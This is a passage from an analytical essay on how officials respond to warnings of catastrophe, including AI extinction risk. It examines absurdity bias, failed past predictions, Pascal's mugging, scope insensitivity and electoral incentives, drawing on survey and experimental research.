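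Private papers can therefore help distinguish disbelief from embarrassment, as well as from electoral caution. An official who finds a warning incredible will dismiss it in private as well as in public. One who fears ridicule will take it seriously in private, and may order a quiet study, but will avoid the subject in public or describe it in blander words. Responses to endorsements also help distinguish the two. If a respected person repeats the warning without adding evidence, an embarrassed official may start to discuss it because doing so is now safer, while his or her private estimate of the risk stays the same. If the endorsement persuades a disbeliever, that official's private estimate will rise as well.

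Party loyalty or an approaching election could also lead officials to say something other than what they believe. An investigator can look for a case in which the same measure was proposed for a more ordinary purpose. If a minister refuses to fund a laboratory to prevent human extinction but pays the same amount for the same laboratory as part of hospital planning, cost was not the obstacle. Asteroid defence was ridiculed before governments funded it, though the idea was just as strange when it received funding.

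Campaigners provide some evidence that embarrassment matters. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes private briefings she gave to British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 for ControlAI, a group that wants the most advanced AI systems regulated. People had told the group that no lawmaker would sign a statement acknowledging a risk of extinction, but one in three of those she met later supported it publicly. Lawmakers also welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions".

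This suggests that outsiders overestimated how unwilling lawmakers were to speak, but it does not show that the lawmakers already believed the warning. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, so many may have changed their minds during the meeting. She also began by showing them a list of eminent scientists and company heads who had signed a similar statement, which makes a warning easier to believe and safer to repeat. There was no comparison group, and lawmakers who accept a meeting may be more sympathetic than those who don't. Even private conversations don't reliably show what lawmakers think, because she found parliamentarians too polite to call an idea stupid. She therefore judged a meeting by what they did afterwards, such as introducing her to a colleague.

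Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that speakers can create the embarrassment themselves, because listeners will treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he reports that elected officials respond better to frank talk of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than to safer subjects such as faked videos. These are the impressions of an advocate who has reason to hope they are right.

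*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a small survey of 89 people before and after they heard a two-sided discussion at Harvard of a book by Soares and Yudkowsky. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20 per cent lowered it. Perhaps the newcomers had found the idea implausible mainly because it was unfamiliar. But newcomers have the most to learn from any talk, whether or not its argument is sound. The audience was also unusual, with a median risk estimate of 70 per cent after the event.

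### How much strangeness should count

An official can defend a quick dismissal by pointing out that most predictions of doom have failed. If false warnings usually sound strange, then strangeness is evidence that a warning is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how strong this evidence is:

odds after = odds before × (share of true warnings that sound absurd ÷ share of false warnings that sound absurd)

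Suppose that 95 per cent of false warnings sound absurd. If 80 per cent of true warnings do too, the official should multiply the odds that an absurd-sounding warning is true by 80/95, or 0.84. A probability of 1 per cent would fall only to 0.84 per cent. If 20 per cent of true warnings sound absurd, the multiplier is 0.21, and the same probability would fall to 0.21 per cent.

Nobody has measured these shares, but they probably depend on the kind of disaster. True warnings about a familiar danger, such as a flood, seldom sound absurd, so a bizarre flood warning deserves suspicion. If the disaster is unprecedented, a true warning will probably sound strange too, so its strangeness is much weaker evidence against it. The defence is therefore weakest for unprecedented risks, where people use it most often.

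Even the larger cut, to 0.21 per cent, may leave the decision unchanged. That is about 1 in 470, and the $10 billion programme considered earlier was worth buying at any probability above about 1 in 44,000. Absurdity would bring a 1 per cent risk down to that break-even point only if it were about 440 times as common among false warnings as among true ones, which requires that fewer than one true warning in 440 sound absurd. An official who rejects such a programme because the warning sounds silly is in effect claiming this, probably without realizing it.

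### Which failed predictions to count

Ben Landau-Taylor gives a careful version of the defence in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He argues that, since the First World War, the Western public has always feared that some technology was about to destroy civilization. In his account, intellectuals typically describe something that would be fatal if taken to an extreme, a few of them argue that it could happen within a decade or two, and activists and film-makers drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest. He thinks that each time, the forecasters infer without justification that something possible in principle will happen soon.

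By a rough count, he describes eight such fears before AI: the weapons of the next great war, nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. The arithmetic used earlier for quiet years also applies to failed predictions. If the eight were independent and a fair sample, their failure would rule out only the possibility that more than 31 per cent of such predictions come true. Three of them are untested, because they describe the effects of a large nuclear war, which has not happened. The other five would rule out only rates above 45 per cent.

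Some of the failures are also debatable. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through air attacks. Civilization survived, but the war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people, and a government that had ignored Baldwin because he exaggerated would have made a terrible mistake. Pollution eased partly because rich countries made industry install filters and treat its waste, and warnings that helped bring this about were not false alarms.

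Sceptics most often cite the failed forecast of the biologist Paul Ehrlich. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted mass starvation during the 1970s. It did not come, and the world has since fed more than twice as many people. His mistake is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts with dates attached, even from scientists. But his forecast did not sound absurd, because famines were familiar and anyone could see that the population was growing. The 1976 US swine flu programme, which prepared for a pandemic that never arrived, also began with an ordinary-sounding warning. These cases are a reason to start out more doubtful of alarming forecasts in general, but they do not show that strange forecasts are wrong more often than ordinary ones.

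The starting odds depend heavily on the reference class, meaning the past cases an official compares the new one with. Donald Trump chose a reference class when he compared AI warnings with climate warnings. Predictions of mass death have a mixed record, because some people foresaw a second world war and a severe new pandemic. Predictions of human extinction have all failed so far, but nobody would be left to record a correct one. If 100 civilizations each received a warning with a 10 per cent chance of coming true, about ten would die out, and historians in the other 90 would all report that such warnings had never been right. If the chance were 50 per cent, about 50 civilizations would survive, and their historians would report the same thing.

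Officials are therefore safest working out the odds from several reasonable classes and checking whether the decision changes. They should choose the classes before seeing which answer each one gives. Even then, the record is only a starting point. Landau-Taylor accepts that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. His best argument against nuclear winter is the technical one that smoke from the Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 did not rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the upper atmosphere sooner than the models implied.

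### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

A different defence is that the warning might be true, but a tiny probability should not determine policy. The usual illustration is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky described in 2007. A stranger demands your money and threatens to use magical powers to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. He is almost certainly lying, but however small the chance that he is telling the truth, he can name enough victims to make paying seem worthwhile. The benchmark has the same weakness if the loss, *L*, can grow without limit.

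Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, raise this objection to making it a global priority to prevent extinction from AI. They compare the case for that priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. If the possible loss is infinite, any probability above zero is enough to justify acting. They add that anyone who really accepted this reasoning would want to halt all AI research or even bomb data centres, and that most AI researchers want neither.

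The main reply is that people who warn about AI do not think the probability is tiny. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, put it at 10 to 20 per cent, though he also said that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Even if an official divided his lower figure by a thousand, the risk would be 1 in 10,000, which is still above the break-even point for the $10 billion programme. Richards and his co-authors, however, call the scenario extremely unlikely, so the disagreement is about the probability and the evidence for it.

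Officials can also limit the size of the loss they consider. Valued at $13 million each, the lives of the 8.2 billion people now alive are worth about $107 quadrillion. If the same programme removed a tenth of the risk to all of them, it would break even at a probability of about one in a million, so a one-in-a-billion chance would not justify it. This limit disappears if officials also count everyone who might ever be born, which is one reason philosophers still argue about the problem.

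Another reply is that a claim should become less probable as its stakes rise, because a liar can make a threat as large as they like. Acting on a minute risk may also create other risks just as large. At one chance in a billion, nobody can tell whether a programme is more likely to prevent a disaster or to cause one. The benchmark assesses each measure separately and counts the harm it would do, so even a large risk does not automatically justify a response such as bombing data centres.

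### Signs in an official's answer

An official who dismisses a warning as absurd will talk about its tone, its source or the film it resembles, but one who has considered it can usually say which step of the argument fails. Richards and colleagues do both. They open by calling extinction by AI a Hollywood plotline, which has no bearing on whether it could happen. But they then argue that AI depends on people for its power, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive. They also describe what would make the danger more credible, such as a fully automated economy or AI with control of weapons of mass destruction. Readers can check these claims, and reject them, without knowing anything about the writers' psychology.

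A warning's resemblance to fiction can mislead people into believing it or dismissing it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues the argument that a century of stories about robot takeovers has taught people to see a takeover as the natural next step. An official who knows the plot from films may instead find the danger childish, but neither reaction is evidence about real machines.

Comments about a warning's source need more care. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people treated his post as a public relations blunder or as marketing. His motives matter if he is asking others to trust his estimate, since a company may gain from making its product sound powerful. They matter much less if he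 offers an argument that outsiders can check.

A brief or joking answer is weak evidence of bias. The blogger Scott Alexander once mocked Saudi Arabia's plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, he points out that every argument eventually rests on an assumption its author thinks it would be absurd to question. Even a careful estimate of the skyscraper's cost would assume that the Saudis have no secret way to build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He suggests that people check how often the claims they dismiss turn out to be true, and ask why a claim reached them at all. If many specialists in a field give the same warning, an official who dismisses it should be able to explain why they are wrong.

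When a minister jokes about a warning, investigators should therefore check whether a technical briefing supported dismissing it. The heuristic is a likely explanation if there was no briefing, nobody asked for one, and the same department routinely studied more ordinary risks that were no more probable. It is a poor explanation when officials give a reason, even a bad one. For example, one parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company were building a dangerous AI system, its board would stop it. That belief is mistaken, but evidence about how boards behave could correct it.

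## Testing for insensitivity to scale

An official may believe a warning and still make the same effort whether the disaster would kill ten thousand people or ten million. The best-known evidence for this kind of error comes from a survey about birds that economists conducted because an oil company expected a lawsuit.

### The bird study

After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected governments to claim damages for wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists price such losses by contingent valuation, a method that asks people what they would pay for something no market sells. Exxon hired a team to test the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) questioned shoppers at two malls near Atlanta about ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were dying. Each shopper read that wire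 nets over the ponds would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, then stated the most their household would pay each year in higher prices for the nets. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

Economists measure this kind of response by its elasticity, the percentage by which a valuation rises when the size of the benefit rises by one per cent. An elasticity of 1 means that the valuation is fully proportional. If people value a benefit of size *S*₁ at *V*₁ and one of size *S*₂ at *V*₂, the elasticity is

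*e* = ln(*V*₂/*V*₁) ÷ ln(*S*₂/*S*₁)

This comes to about 0.02 between the smallest and largest numbers of birds. The true figure is unlikely to be above 0.1, even allowing for the wide variation in individual answers.

Exxon stood to gain if the method failed. The economists maintained that the company did not influence their choice of topics, and Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass. In a companion survey, shoppers would pay no more to limit the harm from all oil spills than from small ones alone. Thirty-four per cent agreed to pay $1,000 when interviewers proposed that price, but only 3 per cent named a sum that high when they chose their own figure. Many shoppers probably had no settled price in mind.

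The shoppers may also have had a sensible reason for their answers. The questionnaire described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million birds on that migration route. Someone who cared about the survival of the flocks rather than individual birds could reasonably have treated all three losses as minor.

That excuse is weaker for human deaths. Yudkowsky cites a survey by Carson and Mitchell (1995) in which the stated risk from drinking water rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. The amount people would pay to remove it rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23, an elasticity of about 0.22.

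### Why large numbers have little effect

Daniel Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people who read about the ponds imagine a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, however many birds there are, and base the amount they would pay on how that image makes them feel. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch also proposed that people pay for the moral satisfaction of helping, which a small cause can provide as well as a large one. Many economists reply that people's motives are irrelevant as long as they would really pay. But a minister is spending other people's money to save lives, and the minister's own satisfaction is a poor measure of how many lives a programme saves.

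The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term "psychic numbing" to mean that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. In an experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), people who had earned $5 for filling in a survey could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. The statistics therefore seem to have weakened the effect of the girl's story. However, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the study with about 1,000 people and hypothetical donations and found no advantage for the single victim, so psychic numbing is a weak basis for diagnosing bias in a particular official.

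People also have trouble telling large numbers apart. In *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022) asked Americans early in the Covid-19 pandemic to rate the effectiveness of relief plans from 0 to 100. A payment of $24,000 per person scored about 36 points more than one of $1,200, but a national package of $2 trillion scored only about 10 points more than one of $100 billion, even though both increases were twentyfold. Because the plans also differed in other ways, the researchers ran a more controlled test in which people memorized the costs of eight programmes and then ranked them. Those who saw costs per head put 19.2 of the 28 possible pairs in the right order, compared with 17.9 for those who saw national totals and 14 expected from guessing. Dividing the totals by the cost of the US Capitol dome, an unfamiliar unit, helped about as much, so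 the benefit came from the smaller numbers rather than their familiarity.

### Surveys that do find sensitivity

Defenders of contingent valuation blame insensitivity to scale on badly designed questions. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that respondents may misunderstand a vague description or doubt that the government could deliver the larger programme. They may also think two programmes would have the same effect. For example, if the government buys a habitat to protect two endangered species, the other three species there benefit too, so respondents have no reason to pay more when the survey lists all five.

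Carson also disputes one of the founding examples. Kahneman had reported that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all the lakes of Ontario than in one small part of the province. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found a difference of 50 per cent. He lists more than 30 tests in which researchers questioned separate groups, and in most of them people would pay more for a larger benefit. Some of the clearest results came from large face-to-face surveys that Carson had worked on, which used extensive visual aids.

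This is a good answer to the claim that people ignore size altogether. But as Carson says, the usual test does not specify how much more people should pay for a larger benefit, so a survey can pass with an elasticity far below 1. Chung (2025) used high-quality video and virtual reality to ask what people would pay to protect 20 or 50 per cent of the Amazon rainforest, and found elasticities of 0.58 and 0.59. At those elasticities, people pay about 70 per cent more to protect two and a half times as much forest. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, found that Norwegians would pay 1,086 kroner to prevent a small Arctic oil spill and 1,869 to prevent a very large one. They report that other researchers have proposed 0.2 or 0.5 as the lowest adequate elasticity.

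Such low thresholds make sense for a household, which has a limited budget and may care less about each extra hectare. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a study in which people would pay $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares of giant panda habitat, but by 200 hectares would pay almost nothing for more. But the benchmark values the ten-thousandth human life saved the same as the first, so an official who applies it should have an elasticity close to 1.

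### How officials value programmes

Toma and Bell (2024), in *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact*, tested people whose work involves such judgements. Their sample, which their 2022 working paper describes in detail, was 191 mostly senior employees of 22 US federal agencies. Each participant valued six hypothetical programmes, such as a community service for people with dementia, by choosing the highest cost at which each programme would be worth funding. The options ranged from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

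Each description listed how many people the programme would reach, which outcome it would change and how long the effect would last. Some outcomes were only a step towards the real goal, and the description then gave the conversion rate. Suppose a campaign reaches 1 million people for a year and gets an extra 10 per cent of them to click on an advertisement for a health group, and one in 100 of those people joins. Its impact is

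1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 year = 1,000 person-years

The experimenters varied these features so that the best version of a programme had 1,000 times the impact of the worst. The officials' valuations had an elasticity of only 0.33 (90 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.45), according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*. Officials responded most to how long the effects lasted, with an elasticity of 0.58. The elasticity was 0.24 for the number of people reached, which is the feature closest to a death toll.

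A sample of 500 members of the public had an elasticity of 0.21 overall, but the difference from officials could be due to chance. The public's elasticity for the number of people reached was 0.32, higher than the officials'. Only 13 per cent of the officials invited took part, so those who did may have been unusually interested in evidence.

Officials might have had good reasons for their answers. They may have had a limited budget in mind, or seen some value in launching any programme at all. They may also have doubted the claims of larger impact, but Toma and Bell told them to assume that every programme would work as described, and the officials' confidence in their answers did not fall as the impact rose.

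Toma and Bell tested two decision aids to find out how much of the insensitivity came from the difficulty of the task. One showed two versions of the same programme side by side, which raised the elasticity by 0.26. The other was a calculator that displayed the annual cost per person helped next to each possible total cost. Officials could have worked out the cost per person from the description, but the calculator still raised the elasticity by 0.20. Pooling the two aids gives the published gain of 0.20 for officials, and the gain for the public was 0.21. Members of the public who had both aids reached an elasticity of about 0.60.

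Presenting the same facts differently does not change an official's budget or values, so at least part of the insensitivity came from failing to do the arithmetic. Members of the public seemed to recognize that the insensitivity was a mistake. When asked how much a valuation should rise if a programme's impact rose tenfold, they typically answered tenfold.

The aids mainly lowered the value officials put on the weakest programmes and hardly changed their valuations of the best ones. Officials in this experiment therefore seem to have overvalued small benefits more than they undervalued large ones. A low elasticity shows that an official's valuations are out of proportion, but only the benchmark can show whether spending on the largest danger is too low.

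### What an elasticity of 0.33 means

If the elasticity is constant, making a benefit *k* times larger multiplies its valuation by *k*^*e*. Doubling the benefit at an elasticity of 0.33 therefore raises the valuation by about 26 per cent. The differences become much larger when the benefit grows by a factor of ten or a thousand:

| Elasticity | Value of 10 times the benefit | Value of 1,000 times the benefit |
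|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (officials, number of people reached) | 1.7 times | 5.2 times |
| 0.33 (officials, overall) | 2.1 times | 9.8 times |
| 0.53 (officials with a decision aid) | 3.4 times | 39 times |
| 1 (fully proportional) | 10 times | 1,000 times |

An official with an elasticity of 0.33 values helping a thousand times as many people about ten times as highly, so each person in the larger group counts for about a hundredth as much as each person in the smaller one. Even with a decision aid, each counts for about a twenty-fifth as much.

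The experiment covered a thousandfold range, but only for ordinary programmes whose benefits were certain. Human extinction would kill about 8 million times as many people as a disaster with 1,000 deaths. Extending the formula that far implies that officials would value preventing extinction only about 190 times as highly as preventing the smaller disaster, but no experiment supports that figure. Valuations might level off well before that point, or they might jump when everyone would die.

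### Extinction and near-extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people see extinction as uniquely bad. They adapted a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. The researchers asked people in Britain and the United States to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills 100 per cent.

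In the main experiment, only 23 per cent of people who saw the basic version agreed with Parfit about which difference was greater. The share was 44 per cent when the victims were zebras, and 47 per cent when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. It was 50 per cent when the researchers pointed out that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe but never from extinction. When people read that survival would lead to a long and far better future, 77 per cent agreed with Parfit.

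This is not straightforward evidence of scope insensitivity. For people alive today, the first 80 per cent of deaths is four times the loss of the remaining 20 per cent, so most participants chose the larger number of deaths. They disagreed with Parfit because they gave little weight to people who do not yet exist, a moral position many philosophers defend. But a reminder about the long-term consequences more than doubled the share who agreed with him, so some of those who disagreed without the reminder had probably not considered those consequences.

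The benchmark calculations so far have counted only living people and still justify large programmes at quite low probabilities, so an official can take extinction seriously without sharing Parfit's view. In later surveys in the United States and China, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2023) found that people thought preventing extinction deserved far more resources. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be about 30 per cent for prevention to become society's highest priority.

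### Signs in budgets and risk registers

Many governments keep a risk register, a list of dangers with scores for likelihood and impact. Suppose impact scores run from 1 to 5 and the top band starts at 1,000 deaths. An explosion that would kill 2,000 people and a pandemic that would kill 20 million both score 5, so they rank the same if they are equally likely. Wide bands are a reasonable way to fit very different disasters on one page, but it is a mistake to treat the scores as amounts. If each band is ten times worse than the one below, a disaster in band 5 is 10,000 times as bad as one in band 1, but its score is only five times as high.

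Investigators can test whether officials are insensitive to scale by looking at how they respond when an estimate changes. A badly designed register is weaker evidence, since its designers may have had floods and train crashes in mind. Suppose government scientists raise the expected death toll of a disaster from 1 million to 100 million, while its probability and the available remedies stay the same. Preventing it is now worth 100 times as much. If officials accept the new figure but nobody reconsiders the measures they had rejected as too expensive, scope insensitivity is a likely explanation. An official with normalcy bias would be more likely to dispute the probability, and one who found the warning absurd would probably never have asked for the estimate.

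Investigators should also check whether officials saw the options together or separately, since seeing two versions of a programme side by side made the officials in Toma and Bell's experiment more sensitive to impact. An official who approved a small programme in March and rejected a much better one in October may never have seen the two together.

Spending that hardly rises with the death toll can still be correct, because extra money may buy little extra safety. Suppose that each $1 billion spent removes 63 per cent of whatever risk remains. Spending *x* billion dollars then leaves a fraction e^(−*x*) of the original risk, where e is about 2.718. If the expected loss (the probability multiplied by the loss) is *M* billion dollars, the government should keep spending until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss. That happens when

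*M* × e^(−*x*) = 1, or *x* = ln *M*

The best budget is about $2.3 billion for an expected loss of $10 billion and about $9.2 billion for an expected loss of $10 trillion. The expected loss is 1,000 times greater, but the best budget is only about four times greater, an elasticity of 0.2. An observer who compared only budgets would therefore judge a government that calculated perfectly to be even less sensitive to scale than the officials in the experiment.

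But those officials were stating what a specified benefit was worth, and that value should rise in proportion to the size of the benefit, no matter how quickly returns on spending diminish. So investigators should ask what the officials would have paid to remove the same share of each risk, or look for the highest price they refused. A department with a sound reason for a flat budget should be able to name the next measure it could have bought and show that it would have cost more than the harm it would have prevented.

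## Testing for short electoral horizons

A minister who believes a warning may still refuse to fund prevention because of the next election. That makes sense only if voters punish such spending, or at least do not reward it, and researchers disagree about how voters respond.

### The odds of vindication before an election

By the formula used earlier for quiet years, a disaster with an annual chance *p* happens at least once in *n* years with probability

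1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At an annual risk of 2 per cent, the chance of a disaster is about 4 per cent over a two-year term, 8 per cent over a four-year term and 45 per cent over thirty years. An official who pays for prevention during a two-year term therefore has about a 4 per cent chance of voters seeing it work before the election, while one who refuses has a 96 per cent chance of reaching the election without a disaster. If fifteen such officials in a row refused, there would be a 45 per cent chance of a disaster during at least one of their terms.

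Suppose the disaster is a flood, and a $200 million barrier would last thirty years and prevent $1 billion of damage in each flood. It would save an average of $20 million a year. Over the barrier's life, those savings are worth about $346 million today at a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, so the benchmark favours building it. But the expected saving over two years is $40 million, a fifth of the cost. If construction takes five years, the official who approves the barrier can expect no savings before the election.

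Longer terms would do little about the rarest disasters. At an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, even thirty years in office would give an official only a 3 per cent chance of seeing one.

### What voters rewarded between 1988 and 2004

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) provides the best-known evidence that voters neglect prevention. Healy and Malhotra combined records of federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness, disaster damage, and votes in five presidential elections for about 3,100 US counties. Relief included compensation for lost crops and help for families after a storm, while preparedness included flood control and planning for earthquakes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

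Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. On average, it took about $27,000 of relief to win one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The margin of error allows for a small effect, but at most about a sixth of the effect of the same percentage increase in relief.

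Healy and Malhotra reached these estimates by comparing each county with itself at other elections, which removes the effects of lasting differences such as a coastal location or loyalty to one party. They also removed the effects of anything that influenced the whole country in a given year, and adjusted for the damage each county had suffered and its previous vote. The remaining evidence comes from counties that received more or less money than was usual for them.

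Presidents influence where the money goes, so this is still not an experiment. Counties received about 1.8 per cent more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party. Adjusting for the previous vote removes part of this bias. But if an administration also favours places where it expects to gain support, the estimated effect of relief will include votes the party would have won anyway.

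The study is also the source of the widely quoted estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness avoids about $15 of later damage. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with a 0.105 per cent fall in damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the increase saved about $49 million and cost $6.7 million, or $7.37 saved per dollar. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the savings would recur in later cycles, each time worth about a third less because of interest and wear, which brings the total to about $15.

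That figure is very uncertain. Sampling error alone puts it between roughly $3 and $27. It may also be too high, because the calculation applies the 0.105 per cent to damage across the whole country, although most of the county records show no preparedness spending to increase. And it is an average, so the best project still waiting for money may be worth less than those already built. Even $3 for a dollar would be a good return, but the estimate is for protection against floods and storms, and we can't assume the same return on preparing for a disaster that has never happened.

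The study's results don't fit the ordinary meaning of "myopic", the word its title uses for voters. Voters responded about as strongly to relief over the whole three years before an election as to relief in the final year. They gave no credit even for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. They rewarded money paid directly to individuals, but not relief that served a whole community, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, so we cannot tell from the data whether voters undervalue prevention or simply reward money that reaches them personally.

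The electoral gain from relief spending was also small. Healy and Malhotra calculated that spending an extra $1 per person on preparedness, about $291 million, would leave the country some $4 billion better off. At $27,000 a vote, the same money spent on relief would win fewer than 11,000 votes out of roughly 100 million. That would seldom decide a national election, though the presidency in 2000 depended on 537 votes in Florida.

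### Voters who want prevention

Votes depend on what voters know as well as on what they want, and few people hear about a new drainage scheme, whereas relief follows a disaster that has been in the news for days. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, therefore asked people directly which they preferred. Of 2,932 American adults surveyed in 2021, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. A second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, found a similar preference, although support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points.

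Each person in the first survey also considered four versions of a governor seeking re-election, who had or had not raised spending on prevention or relief. Respondents read that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising spending on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as raising spending on relief. It increased the share of people who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

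These answers show what voters might do if they knew about the spending and believed it would work. The survey defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which suggests that it will. In a real campaign, an opponent would call the spending waste. But votes on actual measures were consistent with these answers. Gilens and colleagues found 11 general-election referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all such referendums, on any subject, over a similar period.

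Some of those votes came soon after a disaster. Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, although experts had called the state's flood danger a "ticking time bomb" before the storm. Such timing makes it hard to tell support for prevention from the burst of concern that follows any disaster.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness, whereas the federal government had been spending about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness. Patient people were more willing to invest in preparedness, but people who had lived through a disaster were not. Support also rose among both Democrats and Republicans when they learned that a measure was cheap or effective.

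The surveys and the election results can both be right if voters value prevention but rarely notice it. Project Impact, a federal programme, tried to make prevention noticeable. It gave grants to 57 communities in the late 1990s and involved local businesses and leaders. The change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 per cent higher in the counties that took part. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because those counties may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

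Politicians may misread their voters too. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) found that the American public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but that state legislators reported being less responsive to voters' wishes on preparedness. According to the 2035 Initiative's summary of that research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short, one of the researchers behind the governor experiment, tells officials who expect voters to punish spending on prevention that "you are wrong". But his assurance sets a demanding standard, since it applies to projects that are bipartisan, not wasteful and well explained.

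A legislator who says that voters don't want prevention is therefore probably wrong, at least in the United States, but one who says that prevention wins few votes may well be right. A survey could correct the first belief, but if the second is true, it will stay true until somebody tells voters what the spending on prevention achieved.

### How politicians judge for themselves

Politicians might undervalue prevention even if they never had to face voters. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave four decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of citizens. Their *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* contain these results:

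| Task | Politicians tested | Result for politicians | Result for citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: chose the gamble when the options described lives saved | 154 in both framing groups | 41% | 36% |
| Framing: chose the gamble when the options described deaths | as above | 80% | 71% |
| Sunk costs: voted to extend a disappointing programme | 382 | 84% | 71% |
| Status quo: chose the plan presented as current policy | 377 | 67% | 64% |
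| Time: average sum in two years that they preferred to $10 million in six months | 211 | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

The framing task asks people to choose between two responses to a disease outbreak, one with a certain result and one that is a gamble. Both lead to the same number of deaths on average. Describing the results as deaths instead of lives saved nearly doubled the share of politicians who chose the gamble, and citizens reacted in much the same way. The wording of a briefing could therefore change a minister's decision about an outbreak, even when no election is involved.

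In the sunk-cost task, a $500 million loan programme had returned less than officials promised, and the officials wanted another $100 million for it. Politicians were clearly more willing than citizens to agree. Sheffer and colleagues treat this as a tendency to keep spending because of past losses. But the officials also projected that the new money would be repaid and the shortfall recovered, which gave anyone who believed them a good reason to agree. Politicians were no more willing to continue when the past loss was larger, as they would have been if they were only making a sunk-cost error, so some of them may have trusted the projection.

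Politicians and citizens both showed some preference for the status quo, and politicians' preference was hardly stronger. The label "current policy" alternated between two economic plans, so people who ignored it would have chosen the current plan about half the time. A preference for current policy could make officials reluctant to adopt a new programme even when they accept the risk estimate behind it.

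The time task bears most directly on electoral horizons. Politicians chose between $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger guaranteed sum in two years. On average they required about $14.3 million to wait, which implies a discount rate of roughly 27 per cent a year. At that rate, the flood barrier's savings over thirty years would be worth about $74 million today, less than its $200 million cost, so even a politician who never faced re-election would reject it. This calculation applies a rate measured over 18 months to a period of thirty years, and people may be more patient over longer periods.

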